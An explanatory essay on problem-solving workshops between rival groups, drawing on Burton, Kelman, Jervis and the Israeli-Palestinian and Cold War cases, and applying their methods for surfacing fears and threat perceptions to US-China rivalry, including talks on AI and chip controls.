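# Surfacing fears and threat perceptions beneath stated positions in workshops between rival states

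## What lies beneath a stated position?

Problem-solving workshops are private, unofficial meetings in which influential people from two rival groups analyse their conflict with the help of a facilitator but do not negotiate. Scholars began running them in the 1960s. Official negotiators usually exchange prepared positions and keep quiet about the fears that produced them. Workshop organisers try to get each side to voice those fears to the other, and the other to listen.

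When a Chinese official turns down an AI safety proposal, or an American official refuses to lift a chip control, the other side cannot tell from that position alone which fear, if any, lies behind it. Specialists in both countries worry about loss of control, meaning AI systems that their developers or operators can no longer direct or stop. Each country also fears the other. Americans worry about falling behind China, or about keeping an agreement that China breaks. Chinese speakers complain of containment (a policy of limiting a rival's power) and of technology denial (withholding chips, equipment, models or knowledge from a rival, chiefly through export controls).

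### Positions, interests and needs

A position is what a party says it demands or refuses. An interest is the reason the party holds that position, and another arrangement might satisfy that interest just as well. Roger Fisher and William Ury popularised the distinction in their 1981 negotiation manual, *Getting to Yes*. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Books by Roger Fisher*, the manual's advice includes focusing on interests rather than positions and inventing options that benefit both sides.

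The dispute over the Sinai Peninsula, the Egyptian desert that Israel captured in the 1967 war, is a well-known example. At Camp David in September 1978, Egypt demanded all of it back and Israel insisted on keeping part. No line dividing the peninsula could satisfy both, since Egypt would not give up land and Israel would not return to the situation of 1967. The reasons behind the two demands were easier to reconcile. Israel wanted security, and above all did not want Egyptian tanks massed on its border. Egypt, which had only recently shaken off foreign rule, wanted sovereignty over land that had been Egyptian since antiquity. Under the settlement, Egypt recovered the whole peninsula and agreed to demilitarise large parts of it.

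Demilitarisation alone was not enough. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, had earlier proposed to demilitarise three quarters of the Sinai while keeping Israeli settlers and military posts there. Adel Safty, in *Sadat's Negotiations with the United States and Israel* (1991), argues that this amounted to denying Egypt's sovereignty there. He also treats the proposal as a bargaining strategy that made the Egyptians negotiate to recover something they already regarded as theirs. A stated position can therefore come from an interest and still include many demands made for bargaining.

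Fisher's own role in the talks further complicates the case. *Roger Fisher* (2013), a tribute in the *Harvard Law Review*, credits his advice with advancing the negotiations. Both governments also received large packages of American aid. The Sinai case illustrates the distinction between positions and interests very well, but it is weaker evidence that identifying those interests produced the peace.

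Some reasons for a stated position go deeper than interests. John Burton, an Australian diplomat turned scholar who ran some of the first workshops, held that people have basic needs, such as identity and recognition, which they will not trade away. In *Conflict Resolution*, he calls quarrels over physical resources "disputes", where bargaining works, and struggles over needs "conflicts", where he thinks it fails. He argues that people often describe a frustrated need in material terms, as when workers strike for higher wages but the real trouble is how managers treat them, or when governments define a war as territorial but independence is at stake. Recognition, he adds, is not in short supply as land is, so one group can have more of it without another having less. Burton admits that the theory may be false, and says that if it is, the idea of conflict resolution fails too.

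Egypt's claim to the Sinai shows how the two concepts can overlap. Sovereignty in the sense of legal title to the desert was an interest that a treaty could satisfy. But it was also a matter of recognition for Egyptians, who had long remembered foreign domination, and this helps explain why Egypt would not accept a partial offer.

### Fear and threat perception

A fear is the expectation that something a party values will come to harm. Only people have fears, so "China fears" or "America fears" is shorthand for what leaders, officials and publics feel. Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist who developed his own procedure from Burton's early workshops, thinks collective needs and fears drive international conflict. According to Ronald Fisher's (2008) account of Kelman's work, a need becomes pressing when something threatens it (this Fisher is a conflict researcher, not the author of *Getting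 to Yes*). Kelman concludes, according to a summary by the research service GSDRC, that nobody can resolve a conflict without addressing both needs and fears.

Threat perception is closer to a calculation, a party's estimate of what a rival can do to it and intends to do. Two governments can reach different estimates of the same rival. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gives the example of Britain and France between the world wars, when France saw Germany as more of a threat than Britain did. In the years just after the First World War, France was also willing to give up more of its other goals for extra safety. Jervis treats this willingness as separate from threat perception, because a government can agree with its neighbour about the size of a danger and still want far more protection against it.

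In 1978, Israelis feared a sudden attack. Demilitarisation reduced Egypt's ability to launch one, but did much less to change what Israelis thought Egypt intended. For that, *Interactive Conflict Resolution* (Saunders, Diamond and colleagues, 2000) points to Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's visit to Israel in November 1977. Harold Saunders, an American diplomat who worked on the Arab-Israeli talks, believes that Sadat went to show distrustful Israelis that peace with a major Arab country was possible, and that they then gave their government permission to try it. Intentions are harder for intelligence agencies to observe than tanks, and a workshop is mostly useful for talking about intentions.

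### Why rivals hide their fears

A woman selling her house does not tell the buyer she must move by June, because he would offer less. Officials dealing with a rival state have the same motive for concealment, and several others. Their state may be risking its survival rather than some money, and it has no court above it to enforce an agreement as one would enforce the seller's contract.

Jervis uses Rousseau's story of the stag hunt to explain part of the difficulty. The hunters will trap a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but each will stay only if he expects the rest to stay. Suppose one hunter says aloud that he doubts his companions. Stating his fear honestly makes what he fears more likely, because the others conclude that he is likely to leave and become more likely to leave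 themselves, which makes it more rational for him to go.

According to the same article, a state that wants to cooperate should play down how much it would lose if the other side cheated, so that its promise to cooperate looks believable. That means hiding what it fears most. A state that seems to have no choice but to cooperate is also vulnerable, because its rival can demand more by threatening to walk away.

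An admitted fear can also look like weakness. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, expects leaders in such a situation to hold back from reasonable gestures for fear that the adversary will see them as weakness. Admitting fear can also look like guilt. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether a nation that was not planning aggression had any reason to fear the treaty that created NATO. Acheson agreed that it had none, and quoted the Bible on the guilty who flee when no man pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet diplomat who said the alliance frightened him would have been confessing to a planned attack.

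Negotiators also face pressure at home. Where a hostile image of the enemy is part of the national consensus, people consider it dangerous even to believe that the enemy has changed, according to GSDRC's summary of Kelman. A negotiator who comes home and explains the other side's fears with some sympathy takes a personal risk.

### The security dilemma

These motives for concealment would matter less if each side could make itself safe without alarming the other. Often it cannot. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), and his argument runs in steps:

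1. Several groups live alongside one another with no authority above them.
2. Each has to worry that another may attack, dominate or annihilate it.
3. To escape the power of the others, each acquires more power of its own.
4. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst.
5. Their preparations give the first group new grounds for worry. Since nobody ever feels entirely safe, the competition has no natural stopping point.

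This sequence can occur without an aggressor. Jervis contrasts it with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British view half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the British tended to overlook that Germany's colonies and trade were already at the mercy of the British fleet.

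Misunderstanding makes the dilemma worse through what Jervis describes as two linked failures of empathy. Leaders do not see that arms they want only for defence may alarm others, so they do not see that others may be arming out of fear. They assume the rival knows they are peaceful and has no honest reason to arm, so they take its new weapons as proof of aggressive intent. Their first mistake is to assume the rival knows they are peaceful, and someone from the other side could correct it.

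The journalist Stephen Kinzer describes the pattern between the United States and China in his newspaper column *Too often, military defense comes off as offense*. After a summit in 2023, the leaders of the United States, Japan and South Korea vowed to defend themselves against Chinese aggression, and a Chinese government spokesperson called the United States the biggest threat to peace in the region. Kinzer does not test whether either side is sincere, and statements like these would sound the same whether the government making them was frightened or ambitious.

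### Official and unofficial talks

Track I talks are official talks between governments. Track II talks are unofficial and involve people who may influence those governments, such as retired officials, scholars and scientists. Saunders and colleagues argue for having both: "People do not negotiate about their identities, historic grievances, dignity, hopes, or fears."

The two kinds of meeting differ in what people are free to say. Track I delegates speak under instruction, work towards a text that must survive ratification, and have to claim afterwards that they defended their side. They can talk more freely outside formal sessions, and Saunders counts the walks and shared meals at Camp David among its advantages, but they then have to return to drafting. Participants in unofficial talks speak for themselves. They can ask why the other side holds a view, and they can leave without an agreement,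 because the talks are meant to produce a better understanding of the problem. Only governments can turn that understanding into a binding commitment.

Such talks between Americans and Chinese date back to at least 1986, when the American Studies Institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the Kettering Foundation, an American research foundation, began a dialogue. Unofficial talks are not always candid. Saunders observes that some Track II participants are close to government, follow an agenda much like the official one and talk like the government experts they used to be. A problem-solving workshop of Kelman's type is a more demanding form of Track II, with a procedure that discourages people from reciting positions.

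### When interests really conflict

The main objection to this approach is that some interests truly conflict, and no exercise will resolve that. Two games that Jervis compares make the objection more precise. The table ranks four outcomes for one state, from its first choice (1) to its last (4).

| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 1 | 2 |
| It arms while the rival holds back | 2 | 1 |
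| Both states arm | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back while the rival arms | 4 | 4 |

In the Stag Hunt, both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, and each would arm only for fear that its rival will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state does best by arming while its rival holds back, so it has a reason to cheat even if it trusts the rival completely. Cooperation can become rational when the same states face each other repeatedly, but hearing about a rival's fears does not by itself change which outcomes a state prefers.

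In his 2001 article, Jervis concluded that the root of the Cold War was at best a clash of social systems. Historians working in the Soviet archives had found no serious plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe, but Soviet leaders wanted and expected communism to spread. American leaders mostly wanted safety, but believed they could have it only if Soviet influence shrank. A 1952 State Department planning paper dismissed containment as inadequate and said that the United States must be the side that gains. Jervis calls this a "deep" security dilemma: both sides might give up expansion in return for safety, but no available arrangement makes both of them safe. For example, if two countries each feel secure only with the larger army, they cannot both feel secure, however well they understand each other.

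Empathy can even do harm. British leaders in the 1930s, mindful of how the First World War began, thought Hitler had limited grievances and tried to satisfy him. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz, the historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same dilemma as Herz at about the same time, but saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion, even in a quarrel based purely on fear.

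The reply to these objections is more modest than Burton's claim. It accepts that some hostility reflects a real clash, but holds that a workshop can at least separate that clash from the misread intentions around it. Jervis himself gives evidence that this would be worth doing. He doubts that even the best diplomacy could have ended the Cold War. But by the early 1950s there was already the outline of a European settlement that both sides could tolerate, and governments took almost 25 years to formalise it. Jervis thinks they might have reached stability sooner, and with less strife, if each side had understood the other's fears and interests. He takes a similar view of the nuclear competition after the mid-1960s, when fear of inferiority drove both governments more than hope of gain.

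Defensive motives are hard to tell from offensive ones, because the answer can change with each further question. Jervis's example is the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962. At first, both superpowers appeared to be acting defensively. Later research suggested that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted the missiles partly to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which is an offensive motive. But he cared so much about Berlin for defensive reasons, because he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands and shore up the East German regime. Anyone who had stopped at the offensive motive would have misjudged how much room there was for a deal.

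Historians reached that third answer with documents that nobody in Washington had in 1962. Jervis says that behaviour alone seldom reveals motive, since the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Workshop participants can ask their rivals directly what lies behind a position, but they have to judge the reply without documents to check it against, and the person answering may have reasons to exaggerate or invent a fear.

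## How does a problem-solving workshop bring needs and fears into the open?

Officials in a negotiation have good reasons to avoid saying what they fear. The organisers of a problem-solving workshop try to remove some of those reasons. They invite people who cannot commit a government, forbid anyone to quote participants by name, and put off discussing solutions until each side has described its fears and the other has repeated them correctly. Herbert Kelman refined this procedure over more than three decades, mostly with Israelis and Palestinians.

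### From Burton to Kelman

After leaving diplomacy, John Burton taught international relations at University College London, where he founded the Centre for the Analysis of Conflict. He called his workshop method "controlled communication". According to Kelman's *Interaktive Problemlösung*, a German-language account updated to February 2007, Burton invited high-ranking members of the conflicting parties to step outside their official roles and join a private academic discussion. Social scientists who belonged to neither side led the parties in analysing their conflict together.

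Burton set these meetings the ambitious goal of finding a solution to the conflict. Decision makers on each side were to name the participants, who would report any solution back to them. Nadim Rouhana, who later ran workshops with Kelman, describes this plan in a 2000 volume from the US National Research Council.

Kelman, who had fled Vienna as a Jewish child after the Nazi takeover, met Burton in the summer of 1966. Kelman had written for years about what psychology could add to the study of international relations, and he saw Burton's method as a way to put that work into practice. In November 1966 Burton invited him to help run a workshop on the conflict between the Greek and Turkish communities in Cyprus. After the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 they considered a similar meeting for the Middle East, but gave up the plan because they had too few contacts there.

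The first Israeli-Palestinian workshop grew out of a Harvard seminar that Kelman taught with Stephen Cohen in 1971. Students sat in as members of the third party, the people who run a workshop and belong to neither side. Until 1990 Kelman organised single events. Some people came to several, but no group met twice. He and Rouhana then began a continuing workshop, in which a group of influential Israelis and Palestinians met regularly for three years.

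Over this time, the workshops' goal became less direct than Burton's. In *Interactive Problem Solving*, Kelman (1998) wants participants to carry insights and ideas into the political debate and decision-making of their own communities, and does not expect them to deliver a solution to a government.

The emphasis on needs still came from Burton. In *Applying a Human Needs Perspective to the Practice of Conflict Resolution*, Kelman (1990) says he follows Burton's general principles. In *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation*, Kelman, like Burton, distinguishes settling a conflict from resolving it. In a settlement, each side gets what its power allows, and the agreement lasts as long as someone enforces it. Kelman expects a resolution to last longer because it deals with the needs and fears behind the conflict, which gives each side its own reasons to keep it. He still sees value in settlements,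 which can stop a war and give later efforts something to build on. But a resolution requires each side to learn what the other needs before they start to bargain, so Kelman arranged his workshops to put that learning first.

### Who comes, and on what terms

Kelman invited members of parliament, leading figures in parties and movements, retired officers and officials, journalists, and academics who advised governments or appeared in the media. He preferred people from the political mainstream. Participants had to be interested in exploring a way out of the conflict and willing to meet the other side as equals. Each side usually sent three to six people, and the third party had two to four members. Occasionally one senior figure from each side met alone with the organisers.

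Kelman looked for participants who held no office but whom officeholders listened to. He did so because serving politicians, though they could act at once on what they learned, are the least free to think aloud. People far from power can speak freely, but nobody in government has to listen to them.

He faced a similar choice over how friendly the group should become. Participants who distrust each other completely will not say anything useful, but those who grow too close lose credibility at home. He wanted "working trust", the belief that the other side has its own selfish reasons for seeking peace, which participants can hold without liking each other.

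Each side first attended a preparatory session of four to five hours, and the joint meeting lasted two and a half days. According to Kelman, confidentiality was the most important rule. Nobody, including the organisers, could attribute a remark to a named person outside the room. The organisers allowed no audience, press, outside observers or recordings. In the early years some participants took legal or even physical risks by meeting the enemy, so the rule protected them. Confidentiality also gave participants less reason to make speeches.

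Participants had to speak to the other side, and the organisers discouraged them from taking notes or consulting their own colleagues. They were to analyse the conflict as a shared problem, without scoring points. Kelman counted a workshop as a full success, even without an agreement, if participants left with a better understanding of the other side's perspective, their own priorities and how the conflict kept itself going.

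These rules weaken several motives for hiding a fear. Participants who are not bargaining have no negotiating position to protect, and they run less risk at home if they cannot be quoted by name. The rules do much less to keep information from the rival government. Participants may not name a speaker, but they may report what was said, and a workshop that aims to influence policy depends on their doing so. A participant who knows of a real military or technical weakness therefore still has strong reason to keep quiet about it.

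### The five phases

After introductions and a review of the rules, the third party leads the group through a fixed agenda:

1. **Information.** Each side describes the mood in its own society, the range of opinion there about the conflict, and where the participants themselves stand within that range. This breaks the ice and gets people used to treating opponents as a source of information.
2. **Needs and fears.** Each side says which needs a lasting solution would have to satisfy and which fears it would have to remove. The other side listens and may ask questions, but may not debate the answers.
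3. **Joint work on solutions.** The group looks for ideas, on the whole conflict or on one issue, that respond to both sets of needs and fears.
4. **Obstacles.** Participants discuss the political and psychological constraints that would stand in the way of those ideas.
5. **Ways round the obstacles.** They ask what they, their organisations or their governments could do, separately or together. The answers often involve reassurance, such as acts of recognition, symbolic gestures and confidence-building measures.

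At the end of the second phase, the third party asks one side to summarise what the other has said about its needs and fears, and the original speakers may correct or add to the summary. The two sides then swap roles. The group moves on only when the third party judges that each side has understood the other as well as it can at that stage.

The test can catch a summary that repeats a position but leaves out the fear behind it. In an invented example, a Palestinian says that without a state, nobody will protect his people from another expulsion. An Israeli sums this up by saying that the Palestinians want a state, and the Palestinian can tell him that he has left out the fear. The Israeli then has to try again, describing in his own words what Palestinians expect to happen to them. He does not have to agree that an expulsion is likely, or that a state would prevent it.

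This step resembles role reversal, in which one side states the other's case until the other accepts the statement as accurate. It tests only comprehension. A participant could accurately summarise an exaggerated fear, and the person who exaggerated it would readily confirm the summary.

Kelman is strict about the order of the phases. The third party stops anyone who offers a solution before the group has defined the problem, and later accepts only solutions that address the needs and fears participants have already raised. Each participant has to look after both sides' needs, whereas in an ordinary negotiation each delegation looks after only its own. The group doesn't discuss obstacles until the fourth phase, because people who begin with why an idea cannot work tend to stop producing ideas.

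Discussing obstacles can also clarify the reason for a refusal. Someone who says "we could never accept that" may be describing his own fear or predicting what his party, army or voters would do to a leader who agreed. These reasons call for different responses, and official delegates seldom explain which one they mean.

### Why history and law have to wait

People in a long conflict usually arrive ready to prove that their side is right, and they know the dates, treaties and massacres. Kelman asks them not to argue about who is right on the legal or historical facts, and the third party refuses to judge that dispute.

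An Israeli and a Palestinian can argue for two and a half days about who started the war of 1948 without either learning what the other fears will happen next. Kelman thinks historical scholarship and international law cannot by themselves settle questions of truth, justice and responsibility when both peoples see themselves as victims and neither will accept the role of perpetrator, so the two sides also have to reach some accommodation on these questions.

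Participants can still bring up the past to explain a fear. "Your army expelled us in 1948" invites a rebuttal, but the other side can learn what a settlement would have to prevent from "My family lost its home in 1948, and we expect it to happen again."

When the discussion slides back into accusation, the third party can summarise what the two sides have said, press a point that someone skipped over, or note where their views agree and differ. It can also comment on the exchange itself, for example by observing that the participants have just provoked each other the way their societies do. Occasionally it offers a piece of theory that may help. It does not give advice, take sides or judge the ideas that come up.

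A facilitator's comments on the exchange between participants can backfire. Rouhana distinguishes workshops that deal with participants' inner feelings, with how the individuals in the room treat each other, and with relations between the two societies. He and Kelman ran workshops of the last type. People who came for political analysis may resent remarks about their psychology, and some regard them as a breach of the ground rules. A facilitator therefore does better to ask what an angry outburst reveals about the two societies than about the speaker. Other practitioners disagree, and even some who work within Kelman's framework put more weight on personal stories and emotion.

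Postponing the argument over history leaves it unresolved. Kelman lists confronting history and acknowledging responsibility among the conditions for reconciliation, the longer process by which former enemies learn to live together. He asks each side to make some room for the other's truth in its own story, but not to agree on a single history. A group whose main claim rests on a past wrong may still feel that a workshop has already favoured its opponent by setting that wrong aside.

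### Why a settlement can frighten people

Because Kelman's team made no recordings, the record of what participants said consists of the organisers' notes. Kelman opened these notes to Sebastian Müller-Klestil, who used them for a dissertation at the University of Helsinki. *Disarming identities* (Müller-Klestil, 2009) draws on workshops between 1984 and 1999 and compiles the participants' needs and fears. He also finds that participants used national identity in their arguments both to keep the conflict going and to help resolve it.

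Müller-Klestil tries to explain why the mere possibility of resolving a conflict seems to set off fears of annihilation, when peace ought to make annihilation less likely. He argues that a long conflict takes effort to maintain. People would compromise or lose interest if they did not believe that the stakes were high, their own demand just and the other side's demand wrong. National identity supplies these beliefs. What "they" did to "us" at some terrible moment becomes part of what it means to be one of us. People whose identity is tied to a conflict in this way may feel that a settlement takes away part of who they are. Müller-Klestil concludes that national identity has to change, or be "disarmed", before a conflict can end.

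Kelman describes a similar problem between Israelis and Palestinians, who have each denied that the other is a real people with rights in the land because each has seen the other's claim as a threat to its own. Denial also spares people guilt about their own side's violence. A side asked to give up this denial as a condition of peace may hear a demand to give up the core of its identity. Kelman believes that the core can survive the change and even come out stronger, but people have to be convinced of that first.

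We cannot tell from the notes whether this explanation is right. Müller-Klestil built his theory while analysing them, a method called grounded theory, so they cannot also serve as an independent test of it. The note-takers, too, already thought in terms of needs, fears and identity.

If he is right, however, asking about fears only once in a workshop will miss some of them. Early on, a participant will probably talk about what the enemy might do to his people. He may not discover that he also fears what peace would do to them until he has a workable proposal in front of him. Kelman's last two phases partly allow for this, since they cover psychological obstacles and the reassurance that makes it easier to risk an unfamiliar arrangement.

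Both scholars studied peoples who claim the same land and have denied each other's nationhood. The United States and China do neither, so there is less reason to expect their specialists to fear annihilation as they near an agreement on AI. A weaker form of this fear could still appear among people who define their country, or their own careers, by the rivalry.

### Did the workshops help to produce the Oslo accords?

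In 1993 Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) recognised each other and signed the first of the Oslo accords, which set up limited Palestinian self-government. Kelman claims that his workshops helped lay the foundations for this agreement in three ways. They trained people who were ready to negotiate productively, produced ideas that entered the political culture of both societies and later the agreement itself, and helped create a mood in which negotiation seemed possible.

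The careers of Kelman's participants give the claim some support. Four of the six Palestinians in the continuing workshop joined the official Palestinian negotiating team in 1991. After the Labor Party took power in Israel in 1992, several Israeli participants received posts in the cabinet or the foreign ministry. But Kelman had picked these people because they were influential, and many of them might have risen without him. The official team that the four Palestinians joined also did not negotiate the Oslo agreement, which a different group negotiated in secret in Norway.

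Rouhana, who ran the continuing workshop with Kelman and would have shared any credit, finds no clear empirical evidence for the three contributions. He also sees no evidence that unofficial meetings pushed the Israeli government into talks. He gives more weight to strategic causes: Israel faced a continuing confrontation with the Palestinians, the Gulf War had weakened the PLO, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the United States had become the dominant power in the region.

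He thinks these meetings may have made the decision to negotiate easier to carry out. Before the peace process, Israeli law forbade Israelis to meet PLO representatives, though left-wing Israelis had done so for years. The Palestinians who joined the continuing workshop did so on condition that the PLO approved and that one of its members took part, so mainstream Israelis, including members of parliament, a former ambassador and a future minister, sat down with a PLO representative. Such encounters made official talks look less outrageous. By 1993, hundreds of meetings, many arranged by European institutions, had also given many politicians and intellectuals some experience of the other side. When the government found strategic reasons to negotiate, it could draw on their support.

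This more limited claim is plausible, but if it is right, Kelman's workshops were only a small part of a very large effort. Rouhana doubts that other conflicts would attract so much attention and money.

A joint working group under Kelman and Rouhana met from 1994 to 1999 and wrote four papers on the final terms of peace, but in 2000 the official talks at Camp David failed and the second Palestinian uprising began. Kelman's theory explains this as a return of old distrust. People acquire new attitudes to an enemy on top of the old ones, and a change of circumstances can bring the old ones back at full strength. That may well be true, but it allows Oslo to be counted as evidence for the theory without counting what followed as evidence against it.

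### What follow-up studies found

More broadly, Rouhana questions whether the organisers' methods change the participants, and whether the changed participants then change the conflict. He finds mostly anecdotal evidence for the first effect and considers the second even harder to demonstrate. He also complains that most organisers do not explain how participants would influence the conflict.

For a workshop to have an effect at home, participants must learn something, remember it and then use it. Rouhana saw problems at each step. Many participants had begun to see the enemy as human long before they signed up, so that change was not a result of the workshop. At every meeting of the continuing workshop and the later working group, he noticed that participants could not always apply earlier insights to new events, especially when relations outside had turned bad. At home they had heard only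 their own side's explanation of those events, and they had to relearn some earlier lessons. Those who do remember may keep silent for fear of being called traitors, or may water down what they learned until it has little effect.

Organisers are poorly placed to notice these failures. Rouhana points out that they often know the conflict mainly through the workshop and can mistake trust between a dozen people for trust between two nations. They also have funders to satisfy and years of work to justify. Participants who gave up their time have a similar motive to believe the workshop mattered.

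Studies with comparison groups avoid some of this bias, and their results are mixed. Rouhana describes one by Bargal and Bar (1992), who compared Arab and Jewish high school students in Israel who had attended workshops with students who had not, from 1984 to 1988. Attitudes improved in some years and worsened in others. Bargal and Bar suspected that political events influenced attitudes more than the workshops did, but they also thought their questionnaires had missed much of the change.

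A study from Sri Lanka is more encouraging. *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) evaluated an intensive four-day peace workshop held during the country's ethnic conflict. A year later, participants showed more empathy towards members of the other ethnic group than two control groups did, and gave more money to help poor children from that group. The donations matter because participants had to give up money, not just express empathy on a questionnaire.

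The Sri Lankan results show that a difference between participants and others can last for a year in a divided country, which is relevant to Rouhana's worry about forgetting. They are much weaker evidence about Kelman's procedure, because Malhotra and Liyanage were testing the effects of contact between ethnic groups. Sympathy for poor children is very different from an accurate understanding of what a rival government fears, and a private donation doesn't show whether the donor could influence policy.

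Rouhana outlines an experiment to compare the effects of different workshop activities. Each group would spend two 90-minute sessions on one activity: presenting political needs, sensitivity training, discussing forgiveness, or learning negotiation technique. Researchers would then compare how each group thought about the conflict, how far it accepted the other side's needs, and whether it could reach an agreement that served both sides. He suggests using students or simulated conflicts. With real political figures, random assignment and repeated questionnaires would disrupt the meeting, and publishing the data could break the promise of confidentiality.

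Defenders of the method reply that such tests require the wrong kind of proof. Saunders and colleagues suggest that how an idea moves from the margins to the centre of politics is a question more for the history of ideas than for social science. Rouhana accepts that much of the effect may be impossible to measure, and he thinks it unfair to judge a workshop by whether governments sign a treaty. He still expects organisers to say in advance what they hope to change and how, so that others can judge whether the explanation is believable.

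Some of the mechanisms he proposes are modest enough to check. Participants can try out an idea on the other side, learn why it is unacceptable and revise it. They can also identify which disagreements narrow when discussed.

### Equal in the room, unequal outside

Kelman gives both sides the same right to have their needs and fears heard, whatever their relative power. Outside the workshop, Israelis and Palestinians had very unequal power, because Israelis had a state and an army and controlled territory where Palestinians lived.

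Rouhana sees the difficulty arising when participants take their ideas home. A group that gives equal weight to both sides' needs will tend to produce fair proposals, but the stronger side can usually get better terms, so its government has little reason to accept those proposals. Rouhana also asks whether cooperation in a workshop could help make an unequal relationship look legitimate. Many Palestinian activists have come to believe that it can, and they oppose joint meetings altogether. In 2014 some of them disrupted two peace conferences, in Ramallah and East Jerusalem.

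The two sides may want different things from a meeting. Palestinians in the continuing workshop saw the presence of a PLO member as a political gain in itself, because they wanted Israel to recognise the organisation. An organiser who mainly wants to reduce stereotypes may be offering the weaker party something it did not come for.

Kelman replies that the rule of equality applies to how people treat each other during the workshop, and that participants still have to discuss the real imbalance between their societies. Rouhana adds that the weaker side often has fewer means of studying its opponent, so it has more to gain from hearing about the opponent's politics firsthand. He also thinks that a fair proposal the stronger side rejects may become useful to it later, if the balance of power shifts or a new leader takes over. Borrowing a phrase from the political scientist Alexander George,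 he calls this a capital investment in political ideas, and he admits that it may yield nothing.

The United States and China are much closer to equals, and neither can dictate terms to the other, but one can have a large advantage on a single issue. In a discussion of chip controls, Americans would speak for the country that withholds the technology and Chinese participants for the country that is denied it. The Chinese participants would have reason to ask whether describing their fears could change the policy or would only show the Americans how well it was working.

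## How can each side show how a move looks from its own capital?

Governments often alarm each other with moves such as a new missile or a military exercise, and the people who ordered the move may have little idea how it looked abroad. American surveillance planes, for example, fly close to China's coast. American commanders think they need to operate freely there, while Chinese commanders see the flights as a deliberate provocation.

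Workshop organisers can choose from three exercises to reveal such differences. People often confuse the exercises because English speakers call all three "putting yourself in the other side's shoes". The Chinese equivalent, *huanwei sikao*, means roughly "thinking from the other's position".

### Telling, guessing and restating

The table applies each exercise to the surveillance flights.

| Exercise | What happens | Who can say whether the result is accurate |
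|---|---|---|
| Perspective-giving | A Chinese participant tells the Americans how the flights look from Beijing | The speaker, who may exaggerate |
| Perspective-taking | An American participant works out how the flights probably look from Beijing | Nobody, until a Chinese participant comments |
| Role reversal | An American participant states the Chinese case against the flights until the Chinese accept his version | The Chinese participants |

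In perspective-giving, the speaker picks one action by the rival and describes what people in his own capital could see of it. He explains what they concluded about the rival's intentions and which earlier events made that conclusion seem likely. Then he says what they expect the rival to do next and how they have prepared. The listeners may ask questions but do not defend the action. They can learn things they would never have worked out for themselves, such as a memory or a comparison that makes the action look worse than they intended, but only if the speaker chooses to share them.

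In perspective-taking, each side starts with its own action. An American planner would first set aside everything that only Americans know about the flights, including their orders and limits. He would then list what a Chinese radar operator can see and what else American forces are doing in the region, and write down what a cautious Chinese officer might conclude. He can do this alone, before the plane takes off, without disclosing anything to China. The exercise also makes him consider what his own side has done to cause alarm. But he is guessing, and he will guess wrong if the Chinese officer knows or believes something the planner hasn't thought of.

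Role reversal in this form comes from Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who studied conflict. In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), he distinguished fights, where people try to harm an opponent, from games, where they try to outwit him, and debates, where they try to convince him. He thought debaters usually fail because each attacks the other's view, which makes the other defend it harder. According to the encyclopedia article *Rogerian argument*, Rapoport brought the technique of restating a counterpart's views to the counterpart's satisfaction from Carl Rogers's psychotherapy into the study of conflict.

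Rapoport's procedure has three steps:

1. State the opponent's case until he agrees that you have understood it.
2. Name the conditions under which his view would be valid.
3. Look for ways in which the two of you are alike, and encourage him to do the same.

The second step goes further than the summaries in Kelman's workshops, which test only comprehension. An American might say that the Chinese view of the flights would be right if the planes were collecting targets for an attack. A Chinese participant might say that the American view would be right if China were secretly preparing to drive American forces out of the region. Each has named something the two governments could investigate or offer assurances about, without conceding anything.

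The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote a later version of these steps, which many readers know as "Rapoport's Rules". In *Rapoport's Rules*, he explains that the wording is his own, written from memory of letters he can no longer find.

Even people who believe in the steps find them hard to apply. *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), a reply in *Management Science*, accepts the principles for conflicts between individuals but complains that Rapoport ignored them when he commented on the critic's own paper in the same issue.

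A group that uses all three exercises should begin with the guess, because once the Americans have heard how the flights look from Beijing, they can no longer find out how far off their guess would have been. Experiments can test whether any of these exercises makes people feel less threatened.

### Two accounts of distrust between China and the United States

By early 2012, Hu Jintao and Barack Obama had met ten times as presidents, and their governments held more than sixty regular dialogues a year. Lieberthal and Wang (2012), in *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust*, observe that each side understood the other's positions well on all major issues, but neither trusted the other's long-term intentions. They call this "strategic distrust", the belief that the other side will pursue its main goals at the expense of one's own.

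Kenneth Lieberthal, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, had served on the National Security Council. Wang Jisi, at Peking University, specialised in the United States. Neither held office when they wrote the study. Wang wrote the chapter on Chinese distrust of the United States, and Lieberthal wrote the one on American distrust of China. The two chapters are a written form of perspective-giving. Neither man edited the other's chapter or tried to influence it, so neither could tone down what he disliked, and they did not have to agree on which account was right. They wrote the analysis and recommendations together.

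The chapters describe some of the same conduct very differently. Wang writes that American spy planes and ships sometimes come close enough to seriously alarm Chinese units. Chinese military leaders consider this provocative because no other country, not even Russia, faces such daily American pressure. Lieberthal writes that Americans insist on operating freely beyond China's territorial waters because they believe they could not otherwise keep their commitments to allies. He cites the 2001 collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter as an example of Chinese officials insisting on a fictitious version of events.

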